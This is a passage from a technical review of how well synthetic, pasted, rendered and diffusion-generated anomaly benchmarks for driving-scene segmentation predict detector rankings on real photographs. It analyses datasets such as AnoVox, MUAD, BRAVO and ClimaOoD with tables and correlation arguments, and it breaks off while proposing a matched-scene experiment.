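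AnoVox has 245,600 frames from 20-second scenes, with camera and lidar data and 178 anomalous objects. Its automatic scene generator places objects near the centre of the lanes along the car's route, which addresses the main complaint about StreetHazards. Only 14.8% of the camera frames in these scenes show an anomaly, so the set also tests detectors on frames without one. AnoVox also includes a second kind of anomaly, in which a car ahead brakes abruptly and no strange object is present.

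Bogdoll and colleagues trained RbA without outliers on 2,975 normal frames, the same number as in the Cityscapes training set. On AnoVox, it had an AP of 0.7 and an FPR95 of 100%. In tests by de Jorge and colleagues, RbA without outlier training reached an AP of 61.0 on the real photographs of Lost and Found.

Most of that gap probably has little to do with rendering. AnoVox scores detectors in 3D by dividing the space around the car into half-metre cubes. This makes anomalies a much smaller share of what is scored, and Bogdoll and colleagues confirm that scores are higher on the camera images. They also suggest that AnoVox is harder because the same engine draws the anomalies and the training data, so detectors can't rely on a difference in image style. But a real object photographed on a real road has no such difference either, and RbA does well on those images. The training frames may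 have been too uniform, or the scoring by cubes may account for nearly all of the gap. Testing the same detector on comparable real recordings would help settle this, but AnoVox doesn't include such a test, and Bogdoll and colleagues acknowledge the gap between simulation and reality.

Genilotti and colleagues tested eight detectors from industrial inspection on 1,850 AnoVox frames. These detectors learn what normal images look like without class labels. The best AP, now computed over image pixels, was 68, for a method called CFA. The paper concludes that such detectors transfer successfully to road scenes and recommends versions for in-car computers, but all its experiments use simulated roads.

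Their ranking also depends on the network that supplies the features. CFA leads another method, PaDiM, by 68 to 28 with WideResNet, but only by 47 to 46 with DeiT-Small. The larger lead is therefore a poor basis for predicting which of the two would do better on a real road.

### MUAD and control over the weather

Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) put more effort into the physics of the image in *MUAD*. Their renderer models how light from the sky changes with ozone and humidity, simulates individual raindrops, and converts the light reaching the camera into electrons and then into pixel values. MUAD has 10,413 images. Nine classes appear only in the test images: trains, motorcycles, bicycles, bears, cows, deer, moose, food stands and garbage bags.

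MUAD's main addition is control over conditions. Separate groups of test images show anomalies in normal weather, in moderate fog, rain or snow, and in severe fog, rain or snow. Four of the detectors, two based on maximum softmax and two on dropout, wrongly flag the following shares of normal pixels:

| Detector | Normal weather | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, SegFormer | 34% | 55% | 66% |
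| Maximum softmax, DeepLabV3+ | 39% | 67% | 75% |
| Maximum softmax, SegFormer | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Dropout, DeepLabV3+ | 46% | 58% | 68% |

Bad weather makes all the detectors worse and changes their ranking. Dropout with DeepLabV3+ rises from last of the four in normal weather to second in severe weather, while maximum softmax with the same network falls from second to last. Rank agreement between the two conditions is 0.2, although the renderer and the trained networks are the same. Franchi and colleagues report that methods rank similarly on MUAD and on real data, but such comparisons need to be reported with the weather condition used.

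As with StreetHazards, the networks learn from MUAD's own images. *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (2023) describes a competition in which entrants trained on MUAD and were scored against its hidden labels. The results can show which methods best handle fog and unknown objects in this simulator, but neither training nor scoring required real photographs.

A simulator also lets researchers vary only the anomaly. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2024) trains its models in CARLA with bears, horses, cows and elephants as example anomalies. It then tests them on deer in one setting and kangaroos in another, which helps show whether a detector can detect unknown objects in general or only large four-legged animals.

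## Objects painted in by image generators

An image generator can add an unknown object to a street photograph from a written description, so a developer needs neither a cut-out nor a 3D model. The rest of the photograph stays real, so a developer can test a network trained on Cityscapes without retraining it, whereas testing on StreetHazards usually requires retraining.

Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model trained to remove noise from images. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, with a text prompt guiding each step. For inpainting, a program adds noise only to a chosen region and leaves the surrounding pixels unchanged. The model then fills the region with something that fits both the prompt and the surroundings. Unlike a pasted cow, a painted-in one therefore tends to match the street's lighting.

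### How POC adds an object

De Jorge and colleagues first tried InstructPix2Pix, a generator that edits a whole photograph according to a written instruction. When told to add an object, it tended to replace something already in the picture, such as the maker's logo on the recording car. Their own pipeline, POC, controls where the change happens:

1. **Find the road.** Grounded-SAM, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, marks the area that matches "the road". A program picks a region of random size and position inside it. Only birds may go anywhere.
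2. **Inpaint.** The program crops a square around the region, and Stable Diffusion fills the region using the prompt "A good photo of" plus the object's name.
3. **Label.** Grounded-SAM looks for the object by name, and its outline becomes the anomaly label. It searches only the repainted region, because searching the full image often produced false finds.
4. **Reject failures.** If Grounded-SAM finds no such object, the program discards the image.
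5. **Blend.** Each pixel becomes m × generated + (1 − m) × original, where m is the object's mask with a blurred edge. This keeps some shadows and reflections close to the object.

To check whether the first step matters, de Jorge and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one with the object placed on the road and one with it placed at random. People found the first more realistic in 43% of cases and the second in 18%, and had no clear preference in 39%. The advantage is modest partly because road fills much of a Cityscapes photograph, so a random position is often on the road anyway. The generator also paints a different object in each position, even from the same random seed, so the paired images differed in more than position.

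Object size is harder to control. The generator makes a bird smaller than a bin in the same region, but it tends to make objects fill the region, whatever the region's size.

### How Loiseau and colleagues add one

Loiseau and colleagues start with a square box in the lower three quarters of the photograph. Its sides are between a quarter and a half of the image height, or 256 to 512 pixels on a Cityscapes frame. They don't look for the road first, so a box can land on a parked car or a wall.

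They then crop a square centred on the box and one and a half times as wide and high. They resize this crop to 512 by 512 pixels and replace the box with noise, leaving the border untouched to give the generator the surroundings that the object has to fit. The prompt is "A photo of an" plus the object's name. Finally, they resize the finished crop to fit and put it back into the photograph.

The edge of the box can still show, so Loiseau and colleagues add noise to the repainted area again, at a strength of 0.65, and have the model remove it. Grounded-SAM then outlines the object. In their published code, the outlining comes after this second round of noise, which is the safer order because that round can change the object's outline. The code also drops images in which Grounded-SAM finds nothing, and the success rate varies between objects.

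### Errors in the automatic masks

In both pipelines, a model draws the labels, and Grounded-SAM can be inaccurate. When de Jorge and colleagues tested it as an ordinary segmentation model on Cityscapes, its average overlap with the true regions was 42%, compared with 76% to 82% for three networks trained on Cityscapes. Labelling a new object is easier, since the program is given the object's name and searches only a small crop, but neither paper measures how accurate the masks are.

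Mistakes in the masks can greatly increase FPR95. Suppose 8% of the pixels labelled anomalous are really road, and a detector scores every true anomaly pixel above every normal one. To reach 95% recall, it has to flag the 92% that are true anomalies plus three of the remaining eight percentage points. The mislabelled pixels score like any other road, so flagging three eighths of them means flagging about three eighths of all normal pixels. The detector's FPR95 would be about 37.5%, even though it separates anomalies from road perfectly. Its AP would fall much less, to about 93% if 5% of all pixels are labelled anomalous.

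If the mask leaves out part of an object, such as a tail, correctly flagging the tail counts as a false alarm.

The rejection step also biases the selection against strange or poorly visible objects, because it keeps an image only if Grounded-SAM recognises the object. A vehicle's perception system is likely to have the most trouble with those same objects.

Some objects are doubtful anomalies even when their masks are perfect. The 42 objects that Loiseau and colleagues use include a baby, which arguably fits the Cityscapes class "person", and graffiti, which is paint on a wall, a class the network was trained on.

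### Forty networks on generated and real anomalies

Loiseau and colleagues ran the largest study of whether results on generated anomalies predict results on real ones. They tested 40 segmentation networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, using generated anomalies and RoadAnomaly21, which they chose because its objects are of similar size. They used both the full generated set of 23,040 images and a subset of 656 that people had picked for realism, rejecting images with clashing colours or incomplete objects, such as an animal's head without a body.

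None of the 40 networks has an anomaly score of its own, so the study computes one from the class outputs, using either softmax entropy or maximum logit. It then reports Pearson correlations between the generated and real results:

- For the average entropy on the anomalous pixels, the correlation is 0.94 with either version of the generated set.
- For AP, FPR95 and two related detection metrics, it is about 0.8 on the hand-picked images, with both anomaly scores. It is lower on the full set.

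The 0.8 for detection metrics is better evidence than the 0.94 for average entropy, because detection metrics compare anomalous pixels with normal ones. Average entropy on the objects ignores the normal pixels, so a network that is unsure about everything gets a high value on both sets. The 0.94 correlation could be high just because some networks are generally more confident than others.

Even so, the study compares networks rather than anomaly detection methods. It shows that generated images help a developer who has settled on maximum logit to choose the underlying network. It doesn't test whether results on these images would correctly rank maximum logit against feature density, image resynthesis or a detector with outlier training. Those methods differ most in how they react to traces of editing, so a generated test set is most likely to mislead when it is used to compare them.

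The 40 networks also come from only about 15 families, and eight are versions of SegFormer, so they are not independent. The 95% interval around 0.8 would be 0.65 to 0.89 for 40 independent networks, but the real uncertainty is larger.

The number of real photographs used for the result is unclear. Computing entropy on anomalous pixels requires labels, but RoadAnomaly21's are public for only ten validation images and private for its 100 test images. The organisers of the later BRAVO challenge, who include one of the paper's authors, got permission to use the benchmark's data, so Loiseau and colleagues may have had the full set.

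Hand-picking clearly helped, but greater realism may not be the reason. Rejecting incomplete objects probably also removed many bad masks, and the selection changed the mix of objects. Separating these effects would require correcting the masks on the unselected images and recomputing the correlations.

The study also lacks a baseline for its generated anomalies. The natural one would be pasted objects, and without that comparison, it is unclear whether the same 40 networks would also reach 0.8 on Fishyscapes Static. Loiseau and colleagues did include a baseline in a parallel experiment on weather, where they compared their generated images with unedited Cityscapes photographs. Results on the generated night scenes correlated more than twice as strongly with results on real night scenes as results on the unedited photographs did.

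### What a correlation of 0.8 means for picking a network

A developer who compares two networks wants to know how often the one that wins on generated images also wins on real ones. If the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, the probability for a random pair is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

For two randomly chosen networks, let U be the difference between their scores on the generated test set and V the difference between their scores on the real one, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. With r = 0.8, V = 0.8U + 0.6W, where W is random variation unrelated to U. The point (U, W) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. U and V have opposite signs only in two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(0.8), or 36.9°. Together the wedges cover 73.7 of 360 degrees, so the two networks rank in opposite orders on the two test sets about 20%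 of the time and in the same order about 80% of the time.

| Correlation | Random pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.89 | 85% |
| 0.94 | 89% |

Guessing already gets half of the pairs right, so 80% is good but not decisive.

The figure also averages over easy and hard comparisons. Two networks that are two standard deviations apart on the generated images keep their order on real ones 97% of the time, but this drops to 59% when they are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The study includes both small old networks and large modern ones, which are usually far apart.

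A developer's shortlist usually contains only good networks, whose scores lie closer together, while the unexplained variation stays the same size. Under the same assumptions, the correlation among the ten networks with the best scores on generated data is only about 0.55, and about two in three pairs of networks would keep their order.

### BRAVO: generated objects in a competition

The BRAVO challenge used generated objects to test complete systems, including dedicated anomaly detectors. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes six test sets. One of them, Synobjs, has 656 Cityscapes scenes with painted-in objects. These are evidently the images that Loiseau and colleagues picked by hand, though they cover only 26 kinds of object. Another set has real photographs from SegmentMeIfYouCan. Entrants submitted a class and a confidence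 value for every pixel, and low confidence counted as a high anomaly score. The rules banned using generative models to make training data, so entrants could not train their detectors on the traces a generator leaves in images.

Across the submissions, the summary scores on Synobjs and on the real photographs have a correlation of 0.69, but the two scores measure different things. The score for the real photographs combines three anomaly metrics. The Synobjs score also includes six metrics for how well a system labels ordinary pixels and estimates its own errors on them.

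Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, list results for 18 entries, which is enough to undo the mixing. They also give each entry's overall anomaly score O, the harmonic mean of the anomaly metrics on both sets. If R is the anomaly score on the real photographs and G the one on generated objects, then 2/O = 1/R + 1/G, so

G = 1 / (2/O − 1/R).

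For PixOOD, O is 79.1 and R is 66.7, which gives a G of 97.2. The same calculation for some of the other entries gives:

| Entry | Real photographs (R) | Generated objects (G) | Published Synobjs summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 66.7 | 97.2 | 49.4 |
| PixOOD with DeepLab decoder | 74.9 | 94.3 | 56.4 |
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 94.4 | 89.9 | 64.3 |
| DINOv2 large, linear decoder (winner) | 89.9 | 86.4 | 76.7 |
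| DINOv2 small, linear decoder | 83.1 | 61.4 | 68.6 |
| RbA | 64.5 | 54.7 | 29.3 |
| DeiT III, linear decoder | 50.1 | 45.3 | 58.5 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 60.5 | 41.5 | 41.7 |

DINOv2 is a large vision model trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. Kerssies and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of it on Cityscapes.

Over all 18 entries, the rank agreement between R and G is 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.87. Agreement between the published summaries is similar, at 0.67, but it depends on the winning team's six DINOv2 networks. Without those networks, agreement between the summaries falls to zero, while agreement between R and G is 0.75. The published Synobjs summary is therefore a poor way to compare anomaly detection on generated and real objects.

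The six DINOv2 networks rank in the same order on generated and real objects. PixOOD, however, ranks first on generated objects and tenth on real photographs, where it scores 28 points below the best detector. Tests on generated objects therefore ranked variants of one design correctly but did not identify the best detector overall, the case the 40-network study leaves open.

The cause may be the street scenes rather than the objects. PixOOD calibrates its score on Cityscapes training images, and Synobjs places its objects in Cityscapes streets. The real photographs show other streets, and PixOOD may flag parts of them as anomalous.

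The 656 images remain in use. The web page *BRAVO Challenge* for the 2025 round still offers them alongside the real photographs.

### ClimaOoD: generating the street as well

*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates the whole scene. Stable Diffusion first draws a street from a map of labelled regions, for a chosen type of place and weather. A second model, trained on boxes sampled from the drivable area, then proposes a box for the object, which is larger the closer it is to the car. The generator paints the object into that box, and Grounded-SAM produces the mask. The test set has 1,200 images covering 93 kinds of anomaly and six kinds of weather, in places such as tunnels and petrol stations.

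When the street is also generated, the generator's texture distinguishes the object from its surroundings less clearly than in POC. But the normal pixels are then artificial too, and may be unfamiliar to a network trained on real photographs.

Liu and colleagues tested four published detectors on ClimaOoD and on four sets of real photographs. UNO, the only detector not yet mentioned, adds an extra class for outliers.

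| Detector | AP, ClimaOoD | AP, Lost and Found | AP, RoadAnomaly | AP, RoadAnomaly21 | AP, RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 80.5 | 74.5 | 87.2 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
| RPL | 77.3 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 59.0 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 95.5 | 92.8 |
| RbA | 51.0 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 98.4 |

RbA ranks last on the generated images and first on three of the four real sets. Rank agreement between ClimaOoD and the real sets is −0.2, −0.4, 0 and −0.8, in the order of the table. Four detectors are too few to conclude much from this, and agreement among the real sets themselves ranges from −0.6 to 0.8. But the four detectors rank in the same order by AP in all twelve combinations of place and weather that Liu and colleagues report, so RbA's last place is not due to a single scene type.

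False alarms on the artificial streets could explain RbA's result. RbA wrongly flags about 22% of normal pixels on ClimaOoD, but at most 8.4% on any real dataset.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report high correlations with RoadAnomaly21, 0.86 for entropy and 0.87 for maximum logit. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.74 with an older version of Stable Diffusion, so better generators seem to help. But rank agreement with RoadAnomaly21 is zero for the four detectors, so a high correlation of this kind is evidently weak evidence that the images can rank detectors.

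### Training on generated objects is a separate question

Many recent papers use generated objects for training and real photographs for testing. Good results in those papers show that a detector can learn something useful from generated objects, but not that testing on generated images ranks detectors correctly.

Hand-picking the generated images mattered for testing but appears to matter little for training. When Loiseau and colleagues trained RbA on their images, its AP on real photographs rose from 78.4 to 84.9 with the hand-picked images and to 84.8 with all of them. Training with pasted COCO objects gave 85.3.

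*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* generates objects in separate images, cuts them out and blends them into street scenes. Of its 44,500 training objects, 25,051 come from the generator and the rest from COCO. RPL's AP was about four points higher on Lost and Found and on the paper's own 468 web photographs than with the same number of objects without this method, but it was the same on RoadAnomaly. Training on ClimaOoD raised AP in 14 of 16 combinations of detector and real test set.

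How much a network can learn from generated objects also depends on the network. De Jorge and colleagues painted six kinds of animal into Cityscapes and trained ordinary segmentation networks to recognise them. On real animal photographs, a transformer called Segmenter reached an average overlap of 93%, compared with 95% when it was trained on real animals. DeepLabV3+ reached only 30%, compared with 81% when it was trained on real animals.

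Problems arise when the same generator supplies both the training and the test images. The experiments of de Jorge and colleagues make it possible to check this, because they compared training on pasted COCO objects with training on POC's versions of them. The table shows Mask2Anomaly's lead over RPL in AP points. The POC test sets use backgrounds from Cityscapes, IDD (India) and ACDC (bad weather).

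| Test set | Anomalies | Lead after training on pasted objects | Lead after training on POC objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| POC, Cityscapes | generated | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| POC, IDD | generated | 6.8 | −0.9 |
| POC, ACDC | generated | 7.4 | −9.2 |
| Lost and Found | real | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | real | 16.4 | 24.1 |
| RoadObstacle21 | real | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| RoadAnomaly | real | 19.7 | 13.8 |

When both detectors are trained on pasted objects, Mask2Anomaly beats RPL on all seven sets, so a developer testing on POC's images would choose the right one. When they are trained on POC objects, Mask2Anomaly's lead disappears on the POC sets but still averages 11 points on the real ones. RPL apparently learned something about POC's images that doesn't help with real objects. A developer who trains on generated objects should therefore test on real photographs, or at least on images from a different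 generator.

ClimaOoD has a more basic version of this problem, because Liu and colleagues picked its 1,200 test images from the 10,230 images they offer for training. The detectors they ranked had not been trained on ClimaOoD, but anyone who trains a detector on it has to remove the test images first.

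## Causes of disagreement other than realism

RbA ranks last on ClimaOoD's generated images and first on three sets of real photographs. The generator may explain this, but synthetic and real sets usually differ in many other ways too. The table compares Static with three real sets, mostly using figures from Chan and colleagues.

| | Static | Fishyscapes Lost and Found (validation) | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
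|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP of a random score | 2.5% | 0.3% | 14.4% | 0.3% |
| Average anomaly, share of the image | about 2.1% (all anomalies in an image) | 0.13% | 4.12% | 0.10% |
| Position | almost anywhere | mostly on the road | anywhere | on the road |
| Streets | Cityscapes | other German streets, same camera setup | worldwide | Germany and Switzerland |
| Conditions | clear, some synthetic fog | clear | clear, snow | clear, snow, night |

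Lost and Found has real objects instead of the pasted ones in Static, but its anomalies are also smaller and lie on the road, and its images show different streets. Any of these differences could change the ranking.

### Object size

Small objects lower AP partly because they make anomalous pixels rarer. If π is the share of anomalous pixels, R the recall and F the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged, then

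precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The same false-alarm rate lowers precision more when π, the share of pixels that are anomalous, is smaller. This alone can reverse a ranking, as it can for two invented detectors. Detector A scores half of the anomalous pixels above every normal pixel and mixes the other half evenly with the highest-scoring 20% of normal pixels. Detector B mixes all the anomalous pixels evenly with the highest-scoring 1% of normal pixels.

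| Share of anomalous pixels | AP, detector A | AP, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as on Static | 61 | 72 |
| 0.3%, as on Lost and Found | 52 | 23 |

B scores higher at Static's share of anomalous pixels and A at Lost and Found's, although each detector separates the pixels equally well in both sets. Researchers could avoid this effect by comparing FPR95 instead, or by weighting the normal pixels so that both sets have the same π.

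Size also affects which detectors find the object at all. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, present ISSU, a set of Indian driving images with real anomalies. They split the anomalies into four size groups and report F1, which combines precision and recall, for nine detectors. Four of them show the pattern:

| Detector | Tiny | Small | Large | Very large |
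|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 28.5 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 68.3 |
| PixOOD | 22.4 | 43.6 | 51.2 | 20.3 |
| JSR-Net | 21.3 | 27.9 | 35.9 | 5.0 |
| RbA with outlier training | 11.9 | 32.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 |

PixOOD ranks second of the nine methods on tiny anomalies and seventh on very large ones, while RbA rises from eighth to first. Rank agreement between the tiny and very large groups is about zero on these images and 0.13 on ISSU's video frames. All the anomalies are real, so editing can't explain these changes in rank.

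PixOOD and JSR-Net score pixels individually, so they may mistake the middle of a very large object for an ordinary surface. RbA and UNO are mask-based and may not give a tiny object its own region. These differences could plausibly explain the disagreement, though the size groups alone don't prove it.

Size does not explain every reversal. Larger anomalies should favour RbA over a pixel-level detector such as RPL, and Static's anomalies cover about sixteen times as many pixels as a typical one in Lost and Found. But after training on pasted objects, RPL leads on Static and RbA leads on Lost and Found, so some other factor must outweigh size there.

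### Position and the pixels that count

Static counts a missed aeroplane in the sky as heavily as a missed dog of the same size on the road. Like StreetHazards, it therefore penalises detectors that concentrate on the road. RoadObstacle21 has no anomalies off the road and scores only the road itself.

The results depend heavily on which pixels are scored. Laskar and colleagues evaluated eleven Cityscapes-trained detectors twice on the same ISSU photographs, once counting normal pixels across the whole image and once counting only those on the road.

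| Detector | AP, whole image | AP, road only | FPR95, whole image | FPR95, road only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA with outlier training | 56.4 | 76.1 | 80.8 | 68.9 |
| UNO | 55.5 | 66.3 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| PixOOD | 11.4 | 92.3 | 73.7 | 5.1 |
| DaCUP | 5.2 | 86.0 | 50.7 | 9.2 |
| JSR-Net | 3.6 | 80.7 | 55.7 | 11.9 |

The three worst detectors by AP on the whole image are the three best on the road. Across all eleven detectors, the rank correlation between the two evaluations is −0.48. Evaluating only the road leaves out normal pixels, which raises the fraction of anomalous pixels, π, and therefore AP. But PixOOD's FPR95 also falls from 73.7% to 5.1%, which shows that most of its false alarms were off the road.

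Laskar and colleagues explain that roads look much alike across regions. If a network is trained in Germany, Indian asphalt will resemble its training data, but the shops and vehicles beside the road may not. Blum and colleagues relabelled Lost and Found for a related reason, namely that an object's texture distinguishes it from the road more easily than from buildings.

Static is scored on the full frame and RoadObstacle21 is not, so the two sets differ in the task they test as well as in their images. To test the effect of pasting, both sets would need the same scoring region.

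### Unfamiliar streets

Static reuses Cityscapes photographs, so the normal parts of its images closely resemble a detector's training data. Real sets usually bring new places, cameras or weather. To separate this domain shift from the difficulty of the objects, de Jorge and colleagues used POC to insert the same 25 kinds of anomaly into photographs from Cityscapes, IDD and ACDC. The AP values show what happened to two detectors:

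| Detector | Outlier training | Cityscapes | IDD (India) | ACDC (bad weather and night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | none | 35.4 | 42.9 | 10.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | pasted COCO | 93.9 | 85.5 | 72.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | generated street objects | 95.8 | 87.7 | 74.5 |
| RPL | none | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| RPL | pasted COCO | 88.4 | 78.7 | 65.4 |
| RPL | generated street objects | 93.2 | 85.8 | 85.7 |

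When trained with pasted COCO objects, both detectors lose about 8 to 10 points on IDD and 21 to 23 on ACDC, but their ranking stays the same. With generated street objects, Mask2Anomaly leads by about two points on Cityscapes and IDD, but RPL leads by 11 points on ACDC. The same generator produced the anomalies for all three sets, so a change of background can reverse a ranking even when all the anomalies are synthetic.

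De Jorge and colleagues report that performance drops for all methods as the domain shift grows, but in their table Mask2Anomaly without outlier training does better on IDD than on Cityscapes. The individual objects also differ between the three sets, and an object on a dark road may be harder to see.

The score distributions suggest that most of the loss comes from high scores on normal pixels. Anomalous pixels get very high scores on every dataset, whereas the scores of normal pixels vary a lot and are higher on ACDC, RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21. In examples from Mask2Anomaly, normal regions such as the night sky in an ACDC image and an unusual car in an IDD image get particularly high scores.

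Unfamiliar streets can make FPR95 much worse even if the anomaly scores don't change. Suppose the scores of normal pixels follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and those of anomalous pixels follow one with mean 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels is then 2.36, and it flags 0.9% of normal pixels. If unfamiliar streets raise all the normal scores by 1, the same threshold flags 8.8% of normal pixels, and if they raise them by 2, it flags 36%.

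De Jorge and colleagues conclude that real test sets with strong domain shifts can understate how well a detector finds anomalies. They argue that vehicles will operate in areas well represented in their training data, so a test of the risk from anomalies should have no domain shift.

Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, start from the opposite premise, that domain shift is common in real driving. They altered the 30 public Static images with random smog, colour shifts and blur, and compared six detectors on the original and altered versions. PEBAL's AP fell from 92.1 to 57.0, and its FPR95 rose from 1.5% to 97.2%. The other five detectors also had an FPR95 of 90% or more on the altered images.

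The detector ranking changes much more between the versions by AUC than by AP. By AP, only two neighbouring detectors swap places, and rank agreement is 0.94. By AUC, the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one, PEBAL drops from first to last and rank agreement is only 0.09. Most of PEBAL's highest-scoring pixels are still anomalous, which keeps its AP up, but it evidently also gives high scores to many normal pixels.

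The alterations may also have made the pasted objects harder to recognise, but one experiment suggests that this was not the main problem, because most of the information needed to find the objects remained. Segmentation networks often normalise new images using averages of their internal signals stored from training. When Gao and colleagues replaced those averages with ones computed from each test image, PEBAL's AP on the altered images recovered to 82.0 and its FPR95 fell to 4.3%.

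The full ATTA method estimates how unfamiliar an image is, adjusts the averages accordingly and briefly retrains the network on that image. It raises PEBAL's AP by 1.5 points on the original Static images, 6.8 on Lost and Found and 14.0 on RoadAnomaly. The gap between Static and RoadAnomaly shrinks from 47 points to 35, so domain shift probably causes part of it. The remaining 35 points can't be attributed to pasting alone, because ATTA may not remove all of the shift and the objects and their sizes also differ.

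Domain shift can also change how scoring rules rank for one trained network. In *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues compare three such rules on two sets of real photographs. Subtracting the lowest logit from the highest gives the best FPR95 on Lost and Found, at 5.5%, but the worst on RoadAnomaly, at 43.4%. They suspect that logits become less reliable in unfamiliar scenes. They also point out arguable labels in RoadAnomaly, such as an umbrella that could count as part of the person holding it.

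ISSU compares two kinds of training using real anomalies, and its result is milder. When the training images come from India, as the test images do, the best AP on its still images is 79.2, compared with 56.4 for the best detector trained on Cityscapes. The lowest FPR95 is 3.0% with Indian training images and 50.7% with Cityscapes. Despite this large loss of accuracy, the order of the detectors barely changes. When ten detectors are ranked by an F1 score that counts objects instead of pixels, rank agreement between the two kinds of training is 0.87. This leaves out an eleventh detector, whose score of exactly zero after training on Indian images looks like a failed run.

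The argument over whether to include domain shift is partly about where vehicles will drive. The assumption of de Jorge and colleagues nearly holds for a shuttle confined to a few well-recorded streets, at least in good weather, but not for a private car that leaves its city. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, argue that a segmentation model should both handle new surroundings and detect unknown objects, and that existing methods often confuse the two. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* likewise took 218 of its 468 real test photographs from bad weather or night driving.

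A false alarm caused by an unfamiliar building is still a false alarm, but a single average precision (AP) score doesn't show whether a detector missed anomalous objects, flagged normal background, or both. Reporting the scores of normal and anomalous pixels separately would distinguish these errors and show whether a real dataset is harder than a synthetic one because of its objects or its streets.

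### When training and test images share a recipe

The images used for outlier training and those in Static share kinds of object, a camera and much of the editing. The individual objects and streets differ, and Static's blending is more elaborate, but a detector might still do well on Static partly because the test images resemble its training images.

Some rankings fit that suspicion. In the results that Gao and colleagues list, PEBAL, which uses outlier training, beats the Mahalanobis score, which does not, by 92.1 to 27.4 on Static but only 58.8 to 56.6 on Lost and Found. But PEBAL also leads by 31 points on RoadAnomaly, where the objects are real. The Mahalanobis score may be unusually good on Lost and Found because the camera matches the training data and the objects lie mostly on plain road.

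Changing one part of the recipe at a time gives better evidence, and the experiments of de Jorge and colleagues partly allow this. Comparing their two sets of generated training objects tests the effect of shared object classes. One set uses the COCO classes, and the other uses 25 street objects, which include only seven of Static's twelve classes: bird, cat, chair, dog, horse, sheep and sofa. Aeroplanes, boats, bottles, cows and TV monitors are missing.

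| Detector | AP on Static, COCO classes | AP on Static, street objects |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| RPL | 95.1 | 94.4 |
| RbA | 77.6 | 77.2 |

Dropping five of the twelve classes changes AP by less than a point. If matching classes were a major source of Static's high scores, AP should have fallen more. However, seven classes remain, and a detector trained on sheep will probably also detect cows. Training without any of the twelve, or anything similar, would be a stricter test.

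Editing training and test objects the same way doesn't seem to be decisive either. As discussed earlier, replacing pasted training objects with generated ones raises RPL's and RbA's scores on Static. Training on pasted COCO objects raises RPL's AP by 76 points on Static and by 75 on the Cityscapes version of POC's test set, where the anomalies are generated, so the benefit isn't limited to test objects with paste marks. It could still depend on traces common to pasted and generated objects, because both test sets contain edited images.

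Restyling the training objects provides the strongest evidence that networks trained with the usual recipe learn a shortcut. COCO photographs come from many cameras and differ from Cityscapes in colour and texture, so a network can learn to flag whatever looks like a COCO photograph. Zhang and colleagues removed much of this difference with a generative model trained on Cityscapes. The model extracts the content of a COCO object and redraws it in the style of a Cityscapes scene, and they then paste the result into a training image.

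Restyling the training objects raised AP on Lost and Found for all five anomaly scores tested, by 16 to 21 points. With maximum logit, AP rose from 51.8 to 67.4 and FPR95 fell from 12.6% to 9.4%. A difference in style doesn't help a network find objects that were photographed together with the street, so training without that difference should make the network learn something more useful. Restyling may also have helped by adding variety to the training objects.

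This shows that the usual recipe limits performance on real objects, but not that it inflates scores on Static, because Zhang and colleagues tested only on Lost and Found and RoadAnomaly. If the shortcut inflates Static scores, restyling should help much less there than on Lost and Found, and might even lower the score. Equal gains on both would considerably weaken the case for inflation. Running the two trained versions on Static's 30 public images would take little effort.

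The evidence so far suggests that outlier training teaches detectors something that transfers to real objects, but also leads them to flag foreign image styles. This tendency probably raises scores more on Static than on Lost and Found, because Static's objects come from other cameras, but nobody has measured by how much. De Jorge and colleagues' results make it unlikely that shared classes or paste marks account for most of the gain.

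### A test with matched scenes

A cleaner experiment would start with a camera in a fixed position on a closed road. The researchers photograph the empty street, place an object on it and photograph it again. They then produce three artificial versions from the empty photograph, with the object in the same place and at the same size:

- For the pasted version, they cut the object out of a photograph from another camera and blend it in, as Static does.
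- For the rendered version, they scan the object in 3D and draw it into the photograph using the lighting measured on site.
- For the generated version, an image generator paints an object of the same kind into the same region.

The street, weather, camera and scoring region then stay the same, and object size and the share of anomalous pixels stay at least roughly the same. A generator won't reproduce the exact object, so the comparison with generated objects needs many objects of each kind. A fully simulated copy of the street could be added, but it should count as a separate test because it would also change the background.

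Two controls would help explain any differences. The researchers could cut the object out of the real photograph and paste it into the empty one, which keeps the correct lighting and camera and changes little besides the border. They could also include a known object, such as a bicycle, in every version and report its scores separately.

For a choice between detectors A and B, the important quantity is how much A's lead changes:

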